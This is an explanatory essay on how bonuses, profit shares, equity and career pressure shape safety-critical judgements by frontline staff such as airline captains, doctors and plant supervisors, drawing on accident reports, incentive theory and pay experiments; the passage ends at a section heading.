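# How Pay and Incentives Affect Safety-Critical Decisions by Frontline Staff

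## Frontline safety decisions and the ways people are paid

Employers use pay to reward some choices over others, and some employees routinely decide how much danger to accept. For example, pilots decide how much fuel to carry, and doctors decide whether to admit a patient. Economists, psychologists and accident investigators have long asked whether pay distorts these decisions, especially when bonuses, profit shares or company stock reward people for saving money or keeping to schedule. The question now also applies to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because they pay many of the people who judge their models' safety partly in shares.

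A safety-critical decision is a judgement at work that can raise or lower the chance of serious harm, such as stopping a job, discharging a patient or approving the release of an AI model. Frontline staff are the people who make these decisions or directly inform them. At an airline, they include the captain and the dispatcher, who plans the flight from the ground and proposes how much fuel to carry. The term excludes the board and top executives, though they usually choose the pay scheme.

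### A captain's fuel decision

International rules require a jet to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if the flight plan requires one, and still have thirty minutes of fuel left, known as the final reserve. The captain may add discretionary fuel for unforeseen events. Airlines try to limit this extra fuel because its weight makes the aircraft burn more.

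The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) described one such decision in *Boeing 787-8, G-TUIB* (2025). In December 2023, a crew preparing to fly 291 passengers overnight from Cancun to Manchester saw strong winds in the forecast and added 984 kg of extra fuel, enough for about fifteen minutes. The aircraft could have carried far more within its weight limits, but the crew mistakenly expected the wind to drop before they arrived. At Manchester they joined a queue of aircraft waiting for better conditions. East Midlands, their nominated alternate, turned them away. At Birmingham they abandoned the first approach after a windshear warning 240 feet above the ground. They landed on the second with 1,250 kg of fuel, below their final reserve of 1,911 kg. The AAIB's analysis of the fuel decision deals with the misread forecast and does not discuss pay.

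Another airline, British Airways, proposed a bonus of up to 1% of basic salary if its pilots together saved 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide against a 2025 baseline, according to Haynes (2026), in *British Airways drops proposed pilot fuel-saving bonus*. The airline named fuel loading and taxiing as possible areas for savings and told pilots to put safe operation first. The proposal became public in March 2026, when the price of jet fuel had roughly doubled in a month, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie aeriană oferă bonusuri piloţilor care reduc consumul de combustibil*. Pilots rejected the wider pay offer. Their union then consulted them on its parts, and the version they approved in September no longer contained the bonus.

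Such a target would have given one captain almost no incentive on a single night. A tonne of jet fuel produces a little over three tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the Cancun crew had been working towards the target and had left all 984 kg behind, they would have contributed about one part in 19,000 of it, assuming the aircraft would otherwise have burnt all that fuel. The target could still matter if leaving fuel behind became a habit over a year of flights, or if managers and colleagues wanted the target met.

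The fuel decision has three features that recur in hospitals, on drilling rigs and elsewhere. First, caution has a measurable financial cost. *Safety vs. Security* (2019), a paper on attacks against aircraft systems, estimates the extra fuel for one missed approach in a Boeing 737 at about $77 and the second approach at about $139, and cites a UK regulator's estimate of £10,000 to £80,000 for a diversion. Second, harm is rare. Most flights with thin fuel margins land normally, so a captain who always loads little fuel sees years of apparent evidence that the practice is safe. Third, an avoided accident leaves no trace. When an extra tonne of fuel keeps a delay from becoming an emergency, the airline's records show only a heavier fuel load.

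Rewarding staff for recorded results therefore tends to discourage caution unless something else encourages it. Pilots have one strong reason to be cautious because they are on board, but doctors do not share their patients' risk in this way.

### Forms of pay

A salary is a fixed sum for a period of work. It stays the same whatever the captain loads, so it is the natural baseline for comparison. However, a salaried captain may still want to please the employer.

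A piece rate pays per unit of output, such as a mile driven, a tree planted or a passenger carried. British Airways pilots receive something similar, an hourly Flying Pay Supplement, which the airline's first 2026 offer would have reduced (Aviation A2Z, 2026). Which safety decisions this kind of pay affects depends on which unit the employer pays for. Hourly flying pay, for example, gives a tired pilot a reason to accept another flight but no particular reason to skimp on fuel.

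An individual bonus rewards one person for meeting a target. In March 2007, a Garuda Indonesia Boeing 737 approached Yogyakarta at almost double the normal landing speed and overshot the runway, killing 21 people. The airline had recently begun paying bonuses to pilots who saved fuel. In AviationPros' *Union Claim* (2007), the president of the Garuda pilots' association suggested that this policy might have discouraged the captain from abandoning the landing and trying again. His remark, made five weeks after the crash, is a hypothesis about another man's motives.

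Under gainsharing, staff receive a share of the money they help save. The British Airways plan was similar in that the pilots' joint savings would have triggered a payment, but the payment was capped at 1% of salary.

Profit-sharing payments depend on the profit of the whole organisation, so a captain's fuel savings are only one of many things that affect the captain's payment, along with ticket sales and interest payments. According to City AM's *British Airways and the pilot strike*, a company can pay everyone the same amount or in proportion to salary, and it can cap the payment or pay only when profit exceeds a certain threshold. A threshold may matter for safety, because when the year's profit is just below it, a modest saving can decide whether anyone receives a payment.

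Equity is pay in company shares, or in rights to shares, so its value rises and falls with the company's. Employers often promise it all at once, but it becomes the employee's own in stages, a process called vesting. An engineer who receives 4,000 shares that vest in four equal yearly parts, and who resigns after two years, keeps 2,000 and loses the rest. Companies outside the technology industry also offer equity. In 2009 British Airways' pilots voted nine to one for a pay cut of 2.61%, and in return were to receive shares worth £13 million over three years, according to Fliegerweb's *BA zum 2.: Piloten nehmen Lohnkürzungen an*. Employees who own shares have a financial interest in lower costs, and also in avoiding a disaster that would make the share price collapse.

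Employers can attach conditions to several of these forms of pay. Deferral means paying part of a reward years later, and clawback means taking a reward back if the decision behind it turns out badly.

### Appraisal, promotion and dismissal

An employer that pays a flat salary can still put pressure on staff through appraisal, promotion and dismissal. *Part 121 flight crew discouraged from uploading additional discretionary fuel*, published in 2025 by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a complaint about this sort of pressure from pilots at an unnamed Australian airline. Management had begun to send each captain a graph comparing their discretionary fuel with that of every other captain in the fleet. It had also emailed the captains who added the most fuel to ask for reasons whenever they exceeded a set amount, which one pilot gave as 1,000 kg, less than half an hour's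 flying. The pilots feared that captains would carry less fuel than they judged necessary to improve their place on the graph. One pointed out that a captain on late shifts, who may arrive close to an airport's curfew, has good reason to carry more than a colleague on mornings.

The airline replied that it had written to about 1% of captains, for learning purposes, and had threatened nobody. The Australian regulator found the fuel policy compliant and took no action. That finding does not show whether any captain now loads less fuel than he or she would otherwise think right.

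In July 2008, the union for more than 5,000 US Airways pilots took out a full-page newspaper advertisement accusing the airline of threatening to end the careers of pilots who did not cut fuel, according to ABC7 New York's *Pilots claim pressure to reduce fuel* (2008). The Federal Aviation Administration responded to such complaints that year by citing its own analyses. Lincoln Daily News reported that the agency had found no breach of the legal minimum and no case of an airline denying a pilot's request for fuel. The lack of denied requests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it doesn't account for captains who decide not to ask.

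Having to ask for extra fuel can also burden pilots. In *Low-Cost Airline Pilots on Exercising Fuel-Loading Policies*, Dinler, Kumar and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven pilots at three American low-cost carriers. One said that captains at his airline could not add more than 300 lb (about 136 kg) without consulting the dispatcher. Others described calculating, requesting and justifying fuel as one more task in the busy minutes before departure. Some thought the policies made flying riskier, but one called the risk more a matter of business than safety, and another said that dispatchers gladly gave him fuel when he had a reason. The researchers recruited only seven volunteers, through a flight-safety news service and by referral, so the study can show what the pressure feels like to some pilots, but not how many feel it or whether they carry less fuel as a result.

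Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2017), in *A new approach to an age-old problem*, divided 335 Virgin Atlantic captains into four groups for eight months of 2014. All the captains knew that the researchers and the airline were measuring their fuel use. One group received nothing further, a second received information on its own recent performance, a third also received personal targets, and a fourth had targets plus a donation to a charity of the captain's choice for each target met. No captain was paid extra. The captains who were only measured flew and taxied efficiently nearly 50% more often than before, and the airline saved about 7,700 tons of fuel, worth $6.1 million. These figures come from a before-and-after comparison, because Virgin's policies ruled out a group that did not know about the study, and they are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups. In that comparison, targets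 produced further gains in flight and on the ground, and the donations had no detectable additional effect.

The effect of a bonus is hard to judge because a company that introduces one normally introduces measurement and a target too. A change in behaviour afterwards may have little to do with the money.

### Behaviour, judgement and reporting

It is easy to confuse the claims that a pay scheme changes what people do, how much risk they accept, and what they report. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

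The Virgin captains clearly changed their behaviour. The easiest change was in taxiing, where a captain can save fuel without reducing the safety margin in the air. It is less clear whether they also accepted more risk, because Gosnell and colleagues scored all three behaviours they tracked from flight to flight (loading fuel, flying and taxiing) for fuel efficiency. Even the measure closest to safety, the accuracy of the final fuel load, is ambiguous. Captains work out the final adjustment with pen and paper, so a better score could come from more careful arithmetic or from a smaller private allowance for bad luck. A captain who reduces that allowance may know that this takes a risk for the company's sake, or may have come to believe sincerely that less fuel is enough, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

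Incentives can change what staff report without changing their safety decisions. Bruce Meyer, a retired airline captain, told ABC7 New York that he had used ruses in the paperwork to hide the extra fuel he carried as a safety margin. An analyst relying on the airline's records would have wrongly concluded that pressure to carry less fuel was working and had made him less cautious. A bonus for low injury figures, by contrast, can make work look safer than it is, if workers stop reporting injuries but continue to have them.

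### What the evidence can show

Economists can use formal models to work out which way a pay scheme should push a person with given aims, but not how far it will push a real captain. Experiments are better at isolating a cause because the researcher decides who gets which scheme, though they mostly have to measure outcomes common enough to count. Field data from hospitals or haulage firms include real injuries and deaths. However, the companies chose their own pay schemes, and a haulier that pays by the mile may also differ from one that pays by the hour in its routes and drivers. An inquiry can follow one chain of events in more detail than any dataset, but it almost always examines a case that went wrong, and investigators must infer motives after the fact. Company documents show what management asked for. The safety clause in the British Airways plan, for example, is good evidence of the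 instruction pilots would have received, but it doesn't show how they would have loaded fuel.

Serious accidents can be too rare for a before-and-after count to show whether a change in pay affected safety. An airline that makes 300,000 flights a year, with an underlying rate of one serious accident per million flights, should expect 0.3 accidents a year and has about a 74% chance (e<sup>−0.3</sup>) of having none. If a new bonus doubled the accident rate, that chance would fall only to 55%, so a year without a serious accident would still be more likely than not. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the airline would need about thirty years of records, even if it knew the old rate exactly and changed nothing else.

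Investigators therefore turn to warning signs, which are more frequent. At Newark airport, pilots' declarations of minimum or emergency fuel rose from 44 in 2005 to 151 in 2007, as the US transport department's inspector general found in a review covered by ABC7 New York. No aircraft landed with less than the required fuel, so a count of actual breaches would have shown no change. The inspector general suspected that Continental Airlines was pressing its pilots to cut back on fuel, and he cited two management bulletins urging them to do so, according to The Vindicator's *Airlines restrict fuel to cut costs*. The suspicion is reasonable, but the increase could have other causes. Delays were growing in those years, and pilots may have become more willing to declare. More than half of the flights that declared low fuel were Continental's, but this is weak evidence because Continental was the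 airport's dominant carrier.

A bad outcome is also a poor guide to the decision that came before it. UK Aviation News' *Boeing 737 lands at Manchester with just 363kg of fuel* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a Ryanair Boeing 737 flying from Pisa to Prestwick met windshear three times during a storm, and that Manchester at first refused its request to divert there. The crew had expected the bad weather and loaded two tons of extra fuel, according to LBC's *Ryanair plane narrowly escaped disaster after landing with just three minutes left*. At the burn rate implied by the plane's final reserve, that was enough for nearly an hour of flying, compared with fifteen minutes of extra fuel for the crew from Cancun. The Ryanair flight still landed with only a third of its final reserve, while the Cancun flight had about two thirds, so ranking the crews by remaining fuel would put the more cautious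 one last.

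## What economic and psychological theory predicts

Researchers can learn little about a fuel decision from the outcome of the flight, so they need some idea in advance of what effect to look for. Economists predict the effect by assuming that people weigh possible gains against possible losses. Psychologists add that people who stand to gain often misjudge the possible loss.

### How much risk a bonus makes acceptable

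Suppose a shift supervisor at a chemical plant notices an odd pressure reading. Stopping to inspect the valve would cost the firm $100,000. Going ahead saves that money but may cause an accident, which would bring her guilt, physical danger and legal trouble that she would find as bad as losing $10 million of her own. If the probability of an accident is p, going ahead has an expected personal cost of p × $10 million, so she will do it only if she gains more than that. The highest risk she will accept is therefore her gain divided by $10 million.

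On a flat salary she gains nothing, so no risk is worth taking. If she personally receives 1% of the savings, she gains $1,000, and any risk below 1 in 10,000 is worth taking. If the firm instead divides a tenth of its profits equally among 1,000 staff, she gains $10 of the $100,000, and the threshold is only 1 in a million. If she went ahead 100 times a year at exactly the threshold, her chance of causing an accident that year would be about 1% under the personal share and about 0.01% under profit-sharing.

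A higher threshold is not always worse for everyone else. If an accident would do $1 billion of total harm, going ahead makes sense for society at any risk below 1 in 10,000, which is the threshold that the 1% share gives the supervisor. If it would do $10 billion of harm, she accepts risks up to ten times too high. On a flat salary, she never accepts too much risk, but she may shut the plant over a trivial risk.

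The example assumes that the supervisor knows p, but in practice she has to estimate it. It also leaves out the money an accident would cost the firm. If an accident cost $50 million and she bore 1% of that too, her threshold would fall slightly, to 1 in 10,500, but a bonus that cannot drop below zero would not restrain her in this way. Her managers may also reward or punish the decision in other ways, and many people do not calculate like this when lives are at stake. Economic models usually treat the employee as a "rational cheater" who shirks whenever they gain more than they lose by it. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues acknowledge in *Monitoring Motivation and Management* that many non-economists who study employment are sceptical of this picture.

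### A worker with several tasks

The supervisor also decides how hard to look for problems. The standard model of how pay affects such choices comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

It is easiest to start with a worker who has one task. Her measured output is her effort plus random noise, and each unit is worth $1 to the employer. She receives a salary plus a fraction b of her output. She works until one more unit of effort would cost her more than it pays, so a higher b draws more effort. It also makes her income depend more on luck, and the employer has to compensate her for that. The rate that best balances the two is

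b = 1 / (1 + r · C'' · σ²)

Here r is the worker's dislike of financial risk, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which is large when output is a poor measure of effort. C is the personal cost of effort, and C'' is how quickly further effort becomes more burdensome. When C'' is high, a bonus produces little additional work. If r, σ² and C'' multiply to 1, the best rate is 50 cents per dollar of output. If the typical size of the noise doubles, σ² quadruples and the best rate falls to 20 cents. If output measures effort perfectly, σ² is zero and the worker should receive the whole dollar.

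Real firms pay most employees a fixed wage, even where they could measure output well. Holmstrom and Milgrom explained this by adding a second task. Let task 1 be output and task 2 be safety checks, which the employer cannot measure and so cannot pay for. The best rate on output becomes

b = (B<sub>1</sub> − B<sub>2</sub> · C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + r · σ² · (C<sub>11</sub> − C<sub>12</sub>²/C<sub>22</sub>))

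B<sub>1</sub> is the value to the firm of another hour spent on output, and B<sub>2</sub> is the value of another hour spent on checks. C<sub>11</sub> and C<sub>22</sub> are the rates at which output and checks, respectively, become more burdensome as the worker does more of them, and C<sub>12</sub> is the amount by which doing more of one makes the other more burdensome. The worker drops C<sub>12</sub>/C<sub>22</sub> hours of checks for each additional hour she spends on output.

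The numerator matters most. Suppose another hour on output is worth $100 to the plant, another hour on checks is worth $200, and each hour the supervisor adds to output displaces half an hour of checks. The numerator is then 100 − 200 × 0.5 = 0, so the best bonus is zero however accurately the firm measures output. If another hour on checks is worth more than $200, the formula gives a negative rate, which amounts to a fine for producing. Workers could avoid the fine by spoiling or hiding output, so the best bonus in practice is still zero.

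In the extreme case, the two tasks draw on a single pool of attention, and an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on the other. Even a small bonus on output will then lead a worker to spend all her time on output and none on the checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. On a fixed wage, such a worker does not mind how she divides her time and will follow instructions. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, a fixed wage is best even for a worker who does not mind financial risk.

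These results depend on the tasks competing. If walking round the plant to keep production going also makes faults easier to spot, C<sub>12</sub> is negative and the formula gives a larger bonus on output. The results also depend on the employer being unable to see the checks. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom (2018) points out that an employer with even a rough measure of the second task can pay for it directly, or encourage it indirectly by paying less for the first. He is wary of rewarding employees for cutting costs, as gainsharing does. Employees tend to like cost measures because they can control them, but costs are only part of the value that employees create.

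Holmstrom applies the model to the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He argues that the company pushed its exploration arm for measurable results, and that a slight delay in repairing a backup part can seem almost risk-free. He calls this pressure only one likely cause among several, and the example illustrates the model more than it tests it.

Employers can also respond by changing the job. They can make inspections compulsory, or they can put one person in charge of output, with a strong bonus, and another in charge of checks, on flat pay. The economic case for a separate control function is that it allows this split in pay. The split works less well if the person on the bonus can overrule the inspector.

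### Small shares among many colleagues

Profit-sharing gave the supervisor only $10 for going ahead. *Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (Kandel and Lazear, 1992) describes the general problem that, in an organisation of any significant size, each person's effort affects their own share so little that the motive to work should disappear. The paper suggests that guilt, shame, shared norms and mutual monitoring may restore it.

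The same forces could act on safety. Stopping the plant costs the supervisor $10 and the other 999 staff $9,990 in total. If she minds a colleague's loss a tenth as much as her own, the stoppage feels to her like a loss of about $1,009, and her threshold rises back to roughly 1 in 10,000, as if she had the personal 1% share. However, if her colleagues work near the valve, her concern for them also makes an accident seem worse to her. Profit-sharing should therefore be more dangerous when the people at risk are passengers or neighbours than when they are staff.

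Evidence on ordinary work suggests that company-wide bonuses can have some effect. In February 1995 Continental Airlines promised all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus if the company met a punctuality goal. Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found that performance improved and credited small work groups whose members monitored each other. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) gave bonuses to randomly chosen teams in a chain of 193 shops, which raised sales by 3%. But they concluded that peer pressure did little to prevent free-riding, and gave more weight to the way one person's effort makes another's more productive. Brahm, Feylessoufi and Singer (2022), also studying retail, found that incentives raised individuals' productivity by 19% but had no effect on teams, where workers already motivated each other.

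None of these studies measured safety. In an experiment in *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting*, workers who shared in profits were more willing to give management accurate information about their colleagues. In a plant, this information might expose a worker who skips inspections, or one who stops production more often than the others would like.

A small bonus may also influence employees because it signals what management wants. Holmstrom notes that employees want to impress their superiors, and that attaching even modest sums to a measure makes the signal more forceful. The supervisor may ignore the $10 and still conclude that her managers would prefer her to keep the plant running.

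### Sincere misjudgement

The example so far assumes that the supervisor knows the true risk. If that risk is 1 in 5,000, her expected personal cost is $2,000, which exceeds the $1,000 bonus, so she should stop. But if the prospect of the bonus leads her to estimate the risk at 1 in 15,000, her expected cost seems to be only $667 and she goes ahead. She does so without knowingly trading safety for money, because the risk looks small and the decision seems sound to her.

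Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argue that this self-serving bias could arise because self-interest usually influences people automatically, quickly and outside their awareness, while professional duty takes deliberate thought. Deliberate thought can correct an automatic reaction, but it is slow, and people have less capacity for it when their minds are busy. In one experiment they cite, people trying to remember a seven-digit number chose cake over fruit salad much more often than people remembering two digits. A supervisor handling three alarms at once may likewise be less able to correct an automatic reaction.

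Automatic reactions also affect the reasoning that follows. Moore and Loewenstein borrow the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's distinction that people ask whether they can believe a welcome conclusion, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Staff who want to keep working can usually believe that an ambiguous pressure reading is safe. Each decision that passes without incident then makes the next one easier, because people become used to small departures from good practice and reluctant to admit that the earlier ones were wrong. Whom the decision affects also matters, because staff know the colleagues who would lose by a stoppage, while the possible victims of an accident may be strangers whom nobody can yet identify.

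The argument rests partly on an analogy between choosing cake and approving a restart, which are very different decisions. An experienced supervisor may also have practised caution so often that it has become automatic. Moore and Loewenstein apply their claim to many conflicts of interest, but not to every person or occasion.

If Moore and Loewenstein are right, good character gives less protection than people expect. An honest supervisor will refuse to endanger others for $1,000, but she won't correct a biased estimate that she has no reason to doubt. She may even be less watchful. According to an appendix to the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest*, most physicians see themselves as ethical people whose objectivity is not for sale, and therefore believe they can handle conflicts with industry. Penalties for misconduct have a similar weakness, because they deter only people who know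 they are doing wrong. Moore and Loewenstein recommend removing the conflict wherever possible.

The bias need not shrink in proportion to the stake, as it would in a deliberate trade, where $10 has a hundredth of the effect of $1,000. People who want to think well of their employer, or of a project they have worked on for years, may have biased judgement even without any payment. Moore and Loewenstein note that even a nominal attachment to a group can lead people to interpret events in its favour.

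Bias can also spread through a group with a common stake. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who take comfort from expecting a project to succeed and who can accept or ignore bad news about it. If colleagues ignore the news and press on with a failing project, they worsen everyone's prospects, which makes the truth more painful to accept and gives each person a stronger motive to ignore it too. Denial therefore spreads when it harms others, and most readily from leaders, because their mistakes do the most harm to everyone else. A profit share of $10 per decision may do little to change what one supervisor wants, but the scheme gives a thousand people a reason to hope that the plant is sound.

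Bénabou cites some evidence that such optimism can be sincere. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. They were risking their own money, so they probably believed what they were telling investors. But optimists may have been more likely to choose that career.

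### Professional norms and fear of blame

A professional norm can keep the supervisor from weighing the bonus at all. If she believes that nobody restarts a plant with an unexplained reading, she never compares $1,000 with an expected cost. Moore and Loewenstein give the example of drivers who stop at a stop sign on an empty road. They also describe how Arthur Andersen, founder of the accounting firm, refused to approve a large client's inflated profits for any amount of money. His firm later came to present itself as its clients' business partner, and it collapsed after the Enron scandal. Norms can erode over the years, and a pay scheme may contribute to that.

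Fear of blame can make a supervisor either more or less willing to stop the plant. If an accident would also end her career, and she values that at a further $5 million, her threshold under the 1% share falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 15,000. But her managers see every stoppage and almost never see the accident it prevented. If stopping the plant harms her chances of promotion by an amount she values at $5,000, she will accept a risk of 1 in 2,000 on a flat salary, five times the risk she would accept with the 1% share alone. Holmstrom argues more generally that career incentives distort attention much as bonuses do, because some results are more visible than others. In remarks about the Gulf spill reported by MIT Sloan, he said that the employees were not evil but felt they had to deliver to keep their jobs. Removing a bonus may therefore change little if this pressure remains.

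### When rewards weaken other motives

A reward can reduce people's willingness to do something for its own sake, an effect known as crowding out. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) recounts a classic experiment in which students paid to work on a puzzle later played with it less in their free time than unpaid students did. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people treat the offer of a reward as information. A manager who introduces a bonus for inspections may give staff the impression that inspections are tedious, or that she does not trust staff to do them. If so, the bonus has only a weak effect while it lasts, and after she withdraws it, staff are less willing to inspect than they were before she introduced it.

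For a bonus to reduce motivation by signalling bad news, the manager must know something about the task or the worker that the worker does not, and must be more inclined to offer a bonus when that knowledge is discouraging. Otherwise a reward can strengthen motivation. An experienced supervisor probably knows more about inspecting valves than her managers do, so a bonus is less likely to crowd out her motivation than a trainee's.

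The effect on safety depends on what the employer rewards. A bonus for inspections may make staff less conscientious, while a bonus for saving money may weaken their existing willingness to avoid waste. If it does, the bonus for saving money would save less than managers hope, but it would also add less danger than the threshold calculation implies.

Incentives do not always crowd out intrinsic motivation. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* concludes from more recent work that they often encourage helpful behaviour. However, *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis of 40 years of research, found that incentives better predicted the quantity of people's work, while intrinsic motivation better predicted its quality. Careful inspection depends mostly on quality, so bonuses may be a poor substitute for inspectors' intrinsic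 motivation.

### Who takes the job

Pay also affects who applies and who stays. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) cites Edward Lazear's study of the Safelite Glass Company, where productivity rose by 44% after the company replaced hourly wages with a piece rate. Half of the increase came from changes in who worked there. If careful workers produce less, a piece rate will gradually replace them with faster and perhaps less careful ones, even if no individual works differently.

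In Bénabou and Tirole's model, firms cannot observe talent directly, so they use performance pay to attract people who expect to do well under it. Competition for these workers pushes bonuses above the level that best balances rewarded and unrewarded tasks, and workers put less effort into risk management. Each firm would like to rely more on deferring and clawing back bonuses but would lose its best staff if it acted alone. If workers are instead equally productive and differ only in how much they care about the unrewarded task, competition does no harm and may help.

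Selection can also protect safety. People who care about preventing accidents may choose inspection work even at lower pay, whereas a large output bonus would attract different applicants to the same post. People who think the risks are small may be more willing to join a dangerous business and accept its shares as pay, so optimism among its staff does not prove that their pay made them optimistic.

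### Predictions that data could refute

The multitask model predicts that output bonuses harm safety most where careful work is hard to observe and takes time away from production. If bonuses did just as much harm where separate inspectors on flat pay carried out the safety checks, the main reason could not be that production and safety compete for workers' attention.

By the threshold arithmetic, bonuses should change borderline decisions but not clear ones. At a risk of 1 in 100, the supervisor's expected loss equals the firm's $100,000 saving, so no partial share should be enough for her to go ahead. A personal 1% share, worth $1,000, should also have far more effect than a company-wide scheme worth $10 per decision. If the two had similar effects, something other than the money would have to explain it. Peer pressure would be a good candidate if the effect were concentrated in small groups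 whose members see who stopped the job.

People who knowingly accept danger for money can still estimate the risk accurately in private, whereas people with a self-serving bias will underestimate it even when they are paid to be accurate. Experiments that vary people's stakes can therefore test for bias. If a bonus changed decisions but not private estimates, bias would not be the explanation.

If a safety bonus crowds out staff's own motivation to take care, care should fall below its original level after the employer cancels the bonus. A return to the original level would be evidence against crowding out. Selection, in which a bonus changes who joins and who stays, should appear slowly as staff turn over, so a new bonus that had its full effect on the existing workforce within a month must be working in some other way.

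## Experiments that changed how people were paid

Several experiments have randomly assigned participants, ranging from medical students to bank staff, to different pay schemes. All of them measured failures such as too little treatment or a false pollution reading, instead of accidents, which are rarer.

### Doctors paid per service or per patient

Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011), in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour*, asked 42 medical students in Bonn to act as physicians. Each student chose how many services, from none to ten, to give each of 15 imaginary patients. A screen showed what every choice would earn the student and what it would be worth to the patient. Patients did best with three services if their needs were low, five if they were intermediate, and seven if they were high. The researchers donated the money value of the patients' benefits to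 a charity that treats eye disease. The total, about €274, was enough for nine cataract operations.

Twenty students worked under fee-for-service, a piece rate that pays for each service, and they usually earned most by giving ten services. The other 22 received a fixed sum per patient, which health economists call capitation. They paid for treatment themselves, so they earned most by giving none. Capitation works like an extreme form of gainsharing in which the doctor keeps every cent saved. A student who gave a patient no services kept 60 cents, and one who gave seven kept about 36 cents.

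Students paid a fixed sum provided an average of 4.4 services, a third fewer than the 6.6 provided under fee-for-service. An average of five would have been best for the patients.

| Patient's need | Best number of services | Average under fee-for-service | Average under a fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 |
| Intermediate | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 |
| High | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 |

The fixed sum barely affected patients with low needs, because the best treatment for them was already cheap. Patients with high needs received about a fifth too little treatment. They lost 17% of their possible benefit on average, compared with 6% under fee-for-service, though with so few students this difference could be due to chance. Across all patients, the average losses were similar, at 13% under the fixed sum and 10% under fee-for-service, so these averages alone don't show that the sickest patients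 fared worst under the fixed sum.

Money was clearly not the students' only motive. A student on the fixed sum could have earned €9.00 by treating nobody, or €6.93 by always choosing the best treatment. These students earned €7.42 on average. Across both groups, only 8% of choices earned the student the most money possible, and six students gave every patient exactly the best treatment. Those who gave less knew what the patient would lose, because the screen showed them. The experiment therefore tests whether people will trade another person's welfare for money, but not whether money distorts their estimate of the harm, since they did not have to make one.

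Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Using artefactual field and lab experiments to investigate how fee-for-service and capitation*, found that practising physicians, medical students and students of other subjects responded to fee-for-service and capitation in a consistent way.

*Physicians' incentives, patients' characteristics, and quality of care* (Brosig-Koch, Groß and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether a bonus for good treatment could correct the problem. Its 107 participants, 20 of them physicians, first made decisions under fee-for-service or a fixed sum, then made the same decisions with a bonus if the number of services they provided was within one of the best number for the patient. The bonus raised the highest possible profit by 20%. Under the fixed sum, the most profitable choice for a severely ill patient rose from no services to six, one fewer than was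 best for the patient.

The bonus improved care under both schemes. It helped severely ill patients most under the fixed sum and mildly ill patients most under fee-for-service, and these were the patients each basic scheme served worst. In a separate working paper on performance pay, Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016) also found that patients gained on average, but found some sign that the bonus crowded out participants' own concern for patients.

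This kind of bonus requires the payer to know the right answer almost exactly. A health insurer may come close to that for a routine illness with clear guidelines, but an airline cannot tell afterwards whether a captain's fuel load was within one unit of the ideal. The participants also knew for certain how each treatment would turn out, whereas most safety-critical decisions involve risk. According to Brosig-Koch and colleagues, Martinsson and Persson made patients' outcomes uncertain in a 2019 experiment and still found that payment had a strong effect. Under the fixed sum, the more risk-averse participants responded to the uncertainty by giving patients treatment closer to what they needed.

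### Advisers who work for one side

Paying people to be accurate in private can show whether they believe their own biased judgements. Don Moore and Loewenstein had argued that self-interest works largely outside awareness, and Moore later ran such a test. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and one adviser for each side. The advisers first gave their clients an opinion of the company's value, then wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that figure, and nobody could earn anything by favouring the client at this stage.

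The advisers all read the same information, but the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers valued it at $9.8 million.

The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars by which the price favoured their client. A third group received $3, and their clients could award them up to $10 in "future business" after the sale. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the private valuations. But with only 56 advisers, or about nine for each combination of role and pay, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It showed more firmly that advisers on a flat fee were not neutral either.

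Pay did affect the advice that clients saw. About half of the advisers in the first two groups endorsed their client's valuation without changes, but only 17% of those hoping for future business did. Two-thirds of the changes this last group proposed moved the figure further in the client's favour. The private figures do not support the conclusion that the money altered the advisers' beliefs, although an observer who saw only the public advice might have drawn it.

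Most advisers realised that their role had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated how much. Those working for sellers thought it had raised their private figure by $0.9 million on average, and those working for buyers thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together these estimates account for only $1 million of the gap of almost $8 million between the two groups. In a follow-up experiment that paid every adviser a flat fee, 57% bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only 25% were. People who judge their own accuracy this poorly are unlikely to correct a bias when someone tells them to be careful.

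The participants in these negotiations were not professionals. In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases in which a company proposed its own accounting treatment. The auditors approved 29% of the proposals when they imagined that the company had hired them, and 21% when they imagined working for an outside investor. The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had good reason to be wary because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

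These results suggest that a flat salary may not be enough to keep the chemical plant supervisor's judgement neutral if she sees herself as working for the people who want production to continue. It is unclear whether a larger reward for accuracy would help, because $3 gave the advisers little reason to think hard.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

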